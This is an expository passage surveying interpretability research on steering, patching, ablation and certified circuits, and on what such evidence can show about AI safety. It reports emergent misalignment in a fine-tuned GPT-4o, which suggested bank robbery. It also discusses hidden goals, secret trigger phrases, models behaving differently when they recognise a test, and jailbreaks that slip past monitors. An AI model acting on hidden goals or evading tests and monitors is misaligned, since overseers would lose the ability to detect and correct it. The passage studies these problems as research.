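### Activity outside its natural range

Steering and patching can break the matching condition by producing activity that doesn't occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common techniques produce activity that measurably differs from natural activity. This can happen even if every inserted value is natural. Suppose the natural activity of two units fills a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the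 second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

Such departures are often harmless, because they may not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network to show how they can mislead. It receives four numbers, passes them to three units, and answers "A" if any unit is active. Real A inputs activate the first or second unit. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and activates only if the result is positive, which never happens on real inputs.

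The average A input minus the average B input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the real B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), so the third unit computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and turns on. The network answers "A", as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that it never uses to recognise a real A. In an extended version of the network, the same change produces "A" in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others, so a researcher who tests only a few contexts could miss the problem.

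The researcher in this example steered by exactly the difference between the two averages, so keeping to a natural strength is not enough. An average can itself be unnatural. The average A input, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates none of the three units, so the network would not classify it as an A.

One precaution is to measure how far the altered activity is from natural activity. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' replies, flags a patched component if its activity is more than 2 units from its average in Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the activity normally varies. This threshold looks far too low for components with many dimensions, because the squared distance for natural activity equals, on average, the number of dimensions. A typical natural activation in 64 dimensions is therefore about 8 units from the average.

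Distance from natural activity may also be the wrong way to judge whether an intervention's success is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the study, but unusual activity could trigger them. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance (0.5) at identifying these interventions, scoring 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activity than the genuine ones, perhaps because the planted pathways allowed small changes to tip the decision.

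Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen confined each later neuron to the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A refined version scored higher in most of these cases but was no better than chance on one model's pronoun task.

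In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, even though some steered at up to five times the natural strength. This suggests that the most obvious kind of failure is rare. But the same test caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on planted pathways with unnatural combinations, so it provides little evidence about whether natural pathways of that kind exist.

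### Later components that compensate

Ablation can mislead because later components respond to it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes and found that later components made up for part of the loss. This self-repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than replaced the head's contribution. They traced some of it to a rescaling step near the output and some to small groups of neurons.

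Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components credited with "repair" were active all along, although the word suggests spare components that switch on when something breaks. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, leaving a total of 2. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron's contribution rises from −1 to 0. This looks like compensation, but the neuron is following the same rule as before. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

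One study tested whether later components respond gradually to an intervention or switch on only after enough damage. The researchers used four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps between their values on matched true and false statements, and measured the contributions of 81 later components, most of them far smaller than an attention head. Switching on late would produce a bend in the graph, but 68 of the components followed a roughly straight line. Of these, 52 offset the change in the neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the settings in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91.

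The researchers chose components linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may differ elsewhere. But they also tested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the rule, all as counterweights. If some of the circuit's backup heads work this way, they do affect the output on ordinary sentences, which strengthens the case for including them in the mechanism.

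*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that removing one attention head can affect others indirectly. The study removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, one at a time, in Pythia-410M. The contribution of backup heads rose, while that of heads that suppress copying fell almost to zero. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not make the backup heads contribute more, so the earlier rise must have come from changes elsewhere in the network.

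Because of counterweights, two reasonable measures of a head's importance can differ. In the example above, the head contributes 3 directly to the output, but removing it lowers the total by only 2. Researchers should say whether they are reporting a head's direct contribution or the overall effect of removing it.

The result also depends on what replaces the head or neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to 3 for both removes the information about which statement is true. Setting it to 0 looks like deletion but acts as a strong push towards "false", because 0 is as far below the "false" value as that value is below the "true" one.

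Hu and colleagues describe birdsong research, including work by Otchy and others (2015), that suggests a further check. Zebra finches recover from permanent damage to a song area, presumably because the rest of the brain has time to adjust, which it doesn't have when the area is silenced suddenly.

A language model's weights stay fixed during an experiment, so every ablation is like suddenly silencing part of a brain. To imitate a permanent lesion, researchers could remove some attention heads and briefly train the rest of the model on ordinary text that contains no refusals. If the model then refused again, the original ablation had probably disrupted later layers rather than removed something essential to refusal.

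### Silencing one half or both

Combining interventions can show how parts depend on one another. In the experiment on mice preparing to move, by Li and others (2016), activity in both halves of the brain predicts which movement the mouse will make. There are several ways the two halves might maintain this plan, and each predicts a different pattern of results:

| Possible organisation | After silencing one half | After silencing both halves |
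|---|---|---|
| Each half works alone | The silenced half loses the plan | Both halves lose the plan |
| The halves need each other | Both halves lose the plan | Both halves lose the plan |
| Either half can keep the plan and restore the other | The silenced half recovers | Both halves lose the plan |
| Another brain area can restore the plan | The silenced half recovers | Both halves recover |

Only the third row fits the results, because the activity recovered before the movement when the experimenters silenced one half but not when they silenced both halves. Both interventions were needed, since silencing one half could not have ruled out the fourth row and silencing both could not have ruled out the first two.

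The same reasoning applies to attention heads. A model might refuse 90% of harmful requests, 88% after a researcher removes head A alone, 87% after she removes head B alone, and only 20% after she removes both. She can then record B's activity with A removed to find out whether B responds to the loss or was already doing the same job. Unlike the halves of a mouse's brain, two heads can't restore each other while the model processes a single token, because activity passes only from earlier layers to later ones.

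### Patches that succeed by a dormant route

Researchers often patch along a single direction, which they may find by optimising it until the patches produce the right answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work by activating a dormant pathway.

Suppose a layer has an axis that is −3 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, but no later component uses it. A second axis is 0 for every real request, though the model would refuse if it became positive. Patching from a harmful request into a harmless one along the diagonal between these axes moves the harmless request from (−3, 0) to (0, 3), and the model refuses. Neither axis both carries information about harmfulness and affects refusal, but the patch makes the diagonal seem to do both. The geometry is the same as in the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues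 found, except that their second axis had a function in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition also counts intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. The objection is reasonable, because even a model's genuine direction for harmfulness could include a component that later layers ignore. The important question is whether the component they do use varies on real prompts. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to the way they trained and evaluated their patches.

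The planted pathways give each side some support. On the pronoun task, when the pathways acted through visibly unusual neurons, 81 to 100% of the successes from optimised patches depended mainly on those pathways. An optimiser will evidently use a hidden pathway if that is the easiest way to get the right answer, and in that case a high success rate gives no information about the natural mechanism.

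Hidden pathways seem less common in unmodified models. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen prevented the optimiser from using the direction they had already found or the layer's main axis of variation. The optimiser still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of the 2,232 successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, which is encouraging for Wu and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-7B, though, 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task relied heavily on such neurons. These may be natural examples of the problem, but nobody can check this without planted pathways.

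Penalising unnatural activity in later layers of GPT-2 was a partial remedy. It cut the share of successes that depended on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and the patches still succeeded 87 to 89% of the time. But when the researchers also barred the optimiser from the genuine direction, most of its remaining successes on the pronoun task still used planted pathways.

### Heads that fail a transfer test

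Even a patch that works by a natural route may not show what information a component carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three chat models on simple tasks, such as finding the time a few hours before or after a given time. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time questions and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. A probe could also decode information about the task from the heads. After ablating the most important head, Quirke repaired 82% of the damage by restoring that head's original activity on the words of the prompt.

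On this evidence, the head might signal to later layers whether to add or subtract. Quirke tested this by copying the head's activity from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log-probability of the addition question's answer by 1.209. But the corresponding rise was 1.338 when both questions required the same operation. The head therefore carried some information about the source question, but apparently not the choice between adding and subtracting.

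Quirke reports eight heads or groups of heads that passed the earlier tests and mattered mainly while the model read the prompt. None of them transferred the operation. Some patches had almost no effect, some had the opposite effect, and others did no better than the controls.

The transfer test may have missed an effect. As a check, Quirke added a vector already known to represent a task. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The heads' activity might likewise be too weak to override an explicit instruction. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. A head that fails the test may still be part of the mechanism; failure shows only that there is no good evidence for the particular role a researcher had in mind.

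### A matched experiment on refusal

Researchers could combine these precautions to test whether two accounts of refusal describe the same mechanism. Suppose that in one account, activity along a direction in layer 14 leads to refusal, and in the other, six heads in later layers produce it. If both are right, the heads could be part of the process by which the direction leads to refusal.

The following design builds on the matched experiments of Craver and colleagues, but also compares the size of the effects. All the numbers are invented for illustration. The researcher prepares 200 new pairs of requests, each pair differing only in whether the request is harmful. The model refuses 2% of the harmless requests and 90% of the harmful ones. She then runs four experiments on the harmless requests:

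1. **Steer the direction.** Set each request's activity along the direction to the value for its harmful partner. On average, this raises it from 1.2 to 6.2.
2. **Record the heads.** Measure the six heads while steering, and check that their activity moves towards its values on the harmful partner without going past them.
3. **Patch the heads alone.** Leave the direction as it was and give the heads the activity recorded in the second experiment.
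4. **Steer while holding the heads.** Raise the direction again, but keep the heads at their original values.

Here are three possible sets of refusal rates:

| Intervention | Heads carry the whole effect | Heads carry part of it | Heads only respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Steer the direction | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Patch the heads alone | 58% | 25% | 3% |
| Steer while holding the heads | 5% | 40% | 61% |

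In the "whole effect" results, patching the heads has almost the same effect as steering the direction, and steering hardly works without the heads. This supports a single mechanism described at two levels. If the heads carry only part of the effect, the direction must also work by another route, so the circuit is incomplete. If the heads only respond to steering, their activity changes but does not contribute to the refusal.

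Patching the heads might also give 58% while steering with the heads held fixed still gives 60%. The heads are then sufficient but not necessary, like either half of the mouse's brain. The researcher should look for components that change when she holds the heads fixed, and hold those fixed too. If refusals then fall to 5%, she has found a second route from the direction to refusal.

As controls, she should repeat the experiments with six other heads from the same layers, and with another direction that changes the layer by the same amount. She should also copy the heads' activity from a different harmless request, which should not cause refusals. She should measure the direction again a few layers later, in case the model cancels more of the added activity than it would on a harmful request. Finally, values that are natural individually can form an unnatural combination, so she should check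 whether the refusals depend on later neurons being pushed outside their usual range.

Even perfect results on harmless requests would show only how *steering* causes refusals. The model refuses 90% of real harmful requests but only 62% of steered harmless ones, so something else about harmful requests must matter too. The researcher therefore also needs to intervene on harmful requests, where she can lower the direction to its value on the harmless partner, give the heads their values from that partner, or do both.

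If changing either the direction or the heads alone reduces refusals from 90% to about 30%, and changing both reduces them to 28%, the two probably lie on the same route to refusal. But if either change alone leaves refusals at 85%, and both together reduce them to 10%, the direction and the heads would lie on separate routes, either of which is enough for a refusal. That would be evidence against a single mechanism, even if the heads had carried the whole effect of steering on harmless requests.

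## What explanation a safety claim requires

If those refusal experiments went well, they would show how one model comes to refuse harmful requests like those in the 200 pairs the researcher tested. Someone deciding whether to release the model will also want to know, for example, whether it will refuse dangerous requests nobody has thought of yet, or whether it has a goal it hasn't shown. Evidence that settles one of these questions may help very little with another.

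### Five kinds of claim

Safety claims about a model's internals come in at least five logical forms:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This output had this cause | The model complied because a role-play story weakened its signal for harmfulness | A rerun of the same prompt with only that cause changed |
| This model has this mechanism | Some pair of attention heads carries the answer | One pair that passes matched experiments on a stated range of prompts |
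| This change will remove the behaviour | Erasing a direction will stop the model flattering users | A test of the change, including its side effects |
| This will hold on new inputs | A monitor will also catch jailbreaks in other languages | Tests on new kinds of input, or evidence that the same mechanism handles them |
| No mechanism of this kind exists | The model has no hidden goal | Grounds for ruling out every part of the model, on every input that matters |

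The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a particular case would have gone differently if one thing in it had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should match each claim to one of these levels, because evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next.

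A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activity shows only an association. If changing that activity produces more refusals, the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the activity is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak. A counterfactual question is about a single prompt, for example what change in activity would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that worked.

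A researcher can run a network on the same prompt twice, with and without a change, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. This makes the cause of a single output easier to establish than Pearl's ordering suggests. Joshi and colleagues point out that it is still hard to decide what to hold fixed. Suppose a jailbreak weakened a harmfulness signal in layer 14. A researcher can restore the signal and let every later layer respond, or restore it while keeping some later layers as they were. The model might refuse in only one of these cases.

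None of the three levels guarantees that a result will hold on new inputs. If every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, no analysis of those reviews can separate a model's representation of sentiment from its representation of topic. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. The next step is to find data for which those explanations make different predictions.

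A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The ratings depended partly on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the study is better evidence of ambiguous writing than of false findings. But the wording could still mislead a company that relies on one of these papers for a safety decision.

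### Why absence is so hard to show

A researcher can show that a mechanism exists with one good example, but to show that it doesn't exist, they have to rule out every candidate. To do that, they need to cover the whole model and have grounds for calling a part irrelevant.

Most interpretability experiments don't show that a component is irrelevant, because a component with no detected effect may still be part of the mechanism. For example, other components may compensate when it is removed. Ablating many components without finding any sign of a hidden goal is therefore weaker evidence against such a goal than it looks.

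Coverage is just as difficult. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and components outside it may still handle edge cases. This gap matters a great deal to someone looking for a hidden goal, which might affect the model's behaviour only in those cases, though it may not matter much to someone who wants to know how a model usually refuses.

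The available experiments also limit what anyone can rule out. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. A researcher without a magnet could truthfully report that the filings were identical in every test, but would be wrong to conclude that neither was magnetised.

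Some absence claims can still be tested. A researcher can check the claim "No single attention head can switch the model's answer on these prompts" by testing each of the finitely many heads. "The model has no hidden goal" can't be tested this way, because a goal could be spread over any combination of components and researchers don't agree on what would count as one. To test it, a researcher would first have to replace it with a claim more like the one about attention heads.

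### The price of a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu et al., 2026) works out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism, and when no number would be enough. The claims have the form F(θ) > c, where θ is the mechanism, F is a quantity that depends on it, and c is a threshold. For example, F could be the success rate of the best pair of attention heads at switching a model's answer, and c could be 0.9.

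A certificate is a rule for when to stop experimenting and assert the claim. It has level α if the probability of asserting a false claim is at most α, however long the experiment runs. With α = 0.05, that probability is at most 1 in 20.

The price depends on how easily the experiments can distinguish the real mechanism from mechanisms that would make the claim false. He and colleagues measure this with an information distance:

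D* = max over w of [ inf over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ]

Here a is a type of experiment, wₐ is the share of trials given to it, and Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of its results if the mechanism is θ. The mechanisms θ′ are those that would make the claim false, along with any that such mechanisms approach arbitrarily closely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly one result favours θ over θ′ on average. D* is the average evidence per trial against whichever θ′ is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides her trials among the types of experiment as well as possible.

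If D* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with probability greater than α, even after a billion trials. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials on average. (The logarithm is the natural one.)

Suppose a set of components succeeds in 94% of trials, and the claim is that some set succeeds in more than 90%. The hardest alternative to rule out is that this set really succeeds in exactly 90%. The information distance is then

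D* = 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

At α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.00, so the researcher needs at least 293 trials. In a small network with these values, He and colleagues' certificate took a median of about 1,280 trials, partly because it had to identify which of 42 candidate sets was good enough. When the best set succeeded in only 92% of trials, the minimum rose to about 1,260 and the median to about 5,810. Halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

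When the distance is zero, no number of output tests can show which of two networks a researcher has. He and colleagues constructed such a pair, one with loops and one without, that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities at a chosen delay. Recording one internal unit as well identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. This is a good argument for looking inside models, but partial access can fail in the same way. In another of their networks, recordings of some units depend on two hidden units only through the product of their reliabilities. A single intervention on one of the hidden units is enough to determine the two reliabilities separately, which longer recordings can't do.

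The theory also explains why testing outputs can't establish that a model will never do something. Suppose a model never misbehaves, and a tester draws prompts at random. If she wants to certify that it misbehaves on fewer than one prompt in a million, D* is about 0.000001, so she needs about three million prompts without a failure. To certify that the rate is exactly zero, she has to rule out every positive rate, however small, so D* is zero and no finite test is enough.

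Experiments on a model's internals could do better if a hidden mechanism left some trace while the model processed ordinary prompts. A researcher would still need an experiment that reveals the trace.

### What the certified circuits leave open

He and colleagues tried their method on seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the indirect object task, recalling a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions. In each trial, they replaced the activations of a few attention heads at the last token with those from a matching prompt that had a different answer. They counted the trial as a success if the model then preferred that answer.

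They first searched for promising sets of heads and estimated each set's success rate in a pilot. Next, they registered their claims, such as "at most three heads suffice at a threshold of 0.9", and how many trials each should take. Then they ran the real test on new prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials each. The number of trials fell within the registered 80% range for 89% of the certified claims, and every certified set also passed its threshold on a further sample of prompts.

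The certificates are a clear improvement on the usual practice of measuring a circuit's success on a batch of prompts and reporting the result. That practice produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16% of the time with 2,000. In 3,600 audits of language models, no certificate contained such a claim.

Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but their circuits differed in size. Switching the answer took two attention heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in those with 0.5 and 3 billion. An auditor therefore can't assume that a circuit will be the same size in two similar models with the same accuracy.

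The experiment shows that two heads suffice while all the other components run normally. It doesn't show that only those two heads matter. In GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that three heads were enough to switch the answer in the indirect object task, although the hand-traced circuit for that task has 26 heads. The two results are compatible because the three heads can switch the answer only while the rest of the model processes the sentence and produces a name.

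In addition, the certificate shows only that one set of heads is good enough. It does not rule out a second set that could do the same job, and it does not cover prompts unlike those in the test, where the model might rely on other heads.

The claim that no smaller set would suffice is separate, and establishing it takes far more trials. He and colleagues certified 118 claims of this kind. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 trials, while ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000, or about two trials per pair. The Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters has 576 heads, which form 165,600 pairs, about 32 million sets of three and 4.5 billion sets of four. At two trials each, ruling out every set of four would take about nine billion trials.

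Even that would not show that the other heads are irrelevant, since a head that can't switch the answer may still contribute to it or act as a backup.

Refusal illustrates the same gap. In five models, He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 trials to certify that removing a direction would prevent refusal of harmful requests more than 90% of the time. The models originally refused 65 to 91% of a set of 572 harmful requests, and none refused more than 1.4% after the researchers removed the direction. They conclude that the refusals "depend on one direction", but the certificate supports only the claim that removing this direction is enough to stop them. Other directions could also control refusal, as several studies have found in other models. The scoring was simple too, since a reply counted as a refusal only if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens.

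### Understanding everything, or proving it

A complete explanation of a model would make absence claims much easier to support, because an account of everything the model computes would have to include any hidden goal. This is the best argument for near-complete reverse engineering, the goal Leo Gao defends in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao points to progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more rigorously faithful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty.

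A safety claim requires a strict standard of explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one whose steps also match the model's activity layer by layer. Only the second kind could show that the model doesn't reach harmless outputs by a worrying route. But they admit that the whole project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. Some of what a network learns may be memorised answers and unreliable rules of thumb, which nobody can summarise neatly.

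Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer expects complete understanding of models. In *Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*, a 2025 interview, he said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding them well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

Formal methods offer another kind of coverage. A compact proof shows that a model's accuracy, or some other score, is at least a certain number over a whole set of inputs. Running the model on every input would give the exact score, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Knowing the mechanism can shorten the proof by showing which inputs to treat together. Researchers can then measure the explanation's quality objectively by how short the proof is and how close its guarantee comes to the model's real score.

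Unlike sampling, a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, including rare triggers. But someone has to define the claim mathematically, which is easy for "the model never outputs this password" and very hard for "the model has no hidden goal". A guarantee can also be true but too weak to be useful. Proving that a model is at least 60% accurate is little help if its real accuracy is 99% and the concern is about the last 1%.

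Heuristic arguments are a looser alternative to proofs. Researchers estimate a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. If two safety checks each miss one harmful prompt in 1,000, they would initially estimate that one harmful prompt in a million would get past both. If someone then discovers that both checks fail on the same prompts in Bashkir, the estimate could rise to as much as one in 1,000. This flexibility makes heuristic arguments easier to produce, but undiscovered connections are the main danger for safety.

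### Doing better than simpler methods

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's team moved away from reverse engineering and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which resemble the problem they ultimately care about. It recommends starting with prompting, steering, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only if those fail.

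This is a sensible standard for claims about changes and monitors. If a probe catches more harmful requests than a detailed feature graph does, a company should use the probe. Nanda gave an example in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

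Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever made the method succeed will also be present in the real situation. They cite sparse autoencoder probes, which failed when the data changed. Knowing the mechanism can help predict such failures. For example, a monitor that relies on a model's refusal activity in English would probably do badly in Bashkir, where the refusal direction is different.

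The pragmatic standard is less useful for absence claims, because no one can score a method on finding nothing. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and check whether a method finds it. But success shows only that the method finds goals like the planted one, and a goal that arose during ordinary training might be quite different. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both camps have merit but miss something, and that the pragmatic camp keeps research tied to actual behaviour.

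### Judging explanations by their qualities

Another way to judge an explanation is by the qualities that make scientific theories credible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect these "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science and define many of them mathematically. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data researchers already have, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they collect later. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

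log(accuracy) − k

where k is the explanation's complexity. This penalises a researcher who rescues a theory of refusal by adding an exception for every prompt it gets wrong.

Co-explanation measures how well an explanation ties separate observations together. Suppose an explanation gives each of two refusals a probability of 0.5. If the refusals were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. If the explanation gives the pair a probability of 0.45 because it traces both to one mechanism, its co-explanation is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think current methods neglect co-explanation, simplicity and the search for general laws. They consider compact proofs promising because these take many of the explanatory virtues into account.

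The virtues are a good way to choose between rival explanations of the same behaviour, but they are less reliable for judging whether an explanation has missed something. For example, a model might behave well unless a prompt contains a secret phrase that never appears in the researchers' data. "The model behaves well" would then fit the data perfectly and be simpler than the true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to look for observations that could refute their explanations, but that helps here only if someone happens to try the phrase.

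Barez and colleagues propose a more practical scorecard with five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for.
- **Stability:** whether the result survives changes in random seeds, settings and the wording of prompts.
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
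- **Human interpretability:** whether people who read the explanation get better at predicting the model or fixing its errors.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five metrics, along with failures and comparisons to simple baselines. The scores can depend heavily on a researcher's choices. Specificity, for example, is a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others the researcher chooses. If ablating a head changes refusal by 0.6 and three other behaviours by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, its specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Adding another behaviour that the head changes by 0.4 would reduce this to 0.5. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that neither the metrics nor the thresholds for passing are uniquely correct.

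Completeness here refers only to the chosen behaviour. An explanation of refusal could get a perfect score and leave most of the network unexamined, so the score wouldn't support the claim that the network contains nothing else.

Lan and colleagues (June 2026) offer early guidelines for auditors, such as testing on randomly chosen data, repeating an analysis on a randomised model, and following up probes with interventions. They also propose recording the assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. This would be particularly useful for safety claims, because if an experiment failed to replicate, an auditor could find every claim that relied on it. Their guidelines are deliberately minimal, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

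### What medicine and engineering do without

These requirements may seem too demanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and engineers built good bridges long before they understood metals at the atomic level. It would be strange to demand more of AI developers than of doctors and engineers.

The comparison with medicine is fair for some claims. A drug trial shows that a treatment has some effect in patients like those in the trial, whether or not anyone knows why. A developer can likewise show that erasing a direction reduces flattery in ordinary conversations. Medicine also has explicit methods for handling incomplete evidence. Lan and colleagues point to GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical findings, and to a set of coding rules for car and aircraft software as examples for interpretability to follow.

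Drug trials work partly because later patients resemble the earlier ones and nobody is trying to make the drug fail. But people who write jailbreaks search for inputs unlike any in the developer's tests, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. Knowing the mechanism is more valuable when past performance is a worse guide to the future.

A drug trial that measures outcomes without explaining the mechanism can't rule out a rare side effect. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug, and can withdraw it. This approach is reasonable for AI failures that people can see and reverse, but poor for hidden, irreversible ones.

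Engineers often avoid having to prove that a fault is absent. An airliner can fly with one engine stopped, so its safety doesn't depend on proof that its engines can never fail. A developer could similarly replace the claim "this model has no hidden goal" with "if this model has a hidden goal, it can't do serious damage here". The evidence would then concern the model's permissions, how it is monitored and how quickly someone could shut it down.

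Partial explanations can contribute to such a system. The introduction to Wiblin's interview with Nanda suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill in the gaps. How much it helps depends on where the gaps are and whether the model could exploit them.

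## What internal evidence has shown in safety assessments

Developers already rely on partial explanations when they decide whether to release a model or investigate why one has misbehaved. The evidence behind these explanations varies widely. Some researchers changed a model's internal activity and checked the effect on its behaviour, while others only observed it. Barez and colleagues think it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

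### A feature behind broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and others gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a small amount of extra training, or fine-tuning, on insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause inside the model.

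These OpenAI researchers first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad advice in any of eight fields also made the model broadly misaligned. For example, when a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o, and searched it in four steps:

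1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
2. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving at most 10% of its answers incoherent.
3. Steer the fine-tuned models away from those ten features, to see whether they behave better.
4. Read the texts that activate each feature most.

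The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers found this trait through a search, whereas persona vectors start from a description of a trait.

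One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training. Fine-tuning it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, so the model also takes on their other misconduct.

This is good evidence by the standards of interlevel experiments. The feature becomes more active when the behaviour appears, stimulating it produces the behaviour, and inhibiting it reduces the behaviour. The evidence is weakest on the matching condition, because the researchers chose the strongest steering that kept the model coherent. A closer test would raise the feature's activity in the original model by exactly the amount that fine-tuning raises it, then lower it by the same amount in the fine-tuned model.

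The name "toxic persona" also makes the mechanism sound simpler than it is. Steering with that feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Different training data led to different mixtures of misconduct, and none matched the effect of any one feature. The researchers suggest that finding out how these features interact and drive the output may require work on circuits.

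### An alarm before the misconduct

A more ambitious claim is that the toxic persona feature can be used to detect misalignment before it shows in the model's behaviour. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. But the feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

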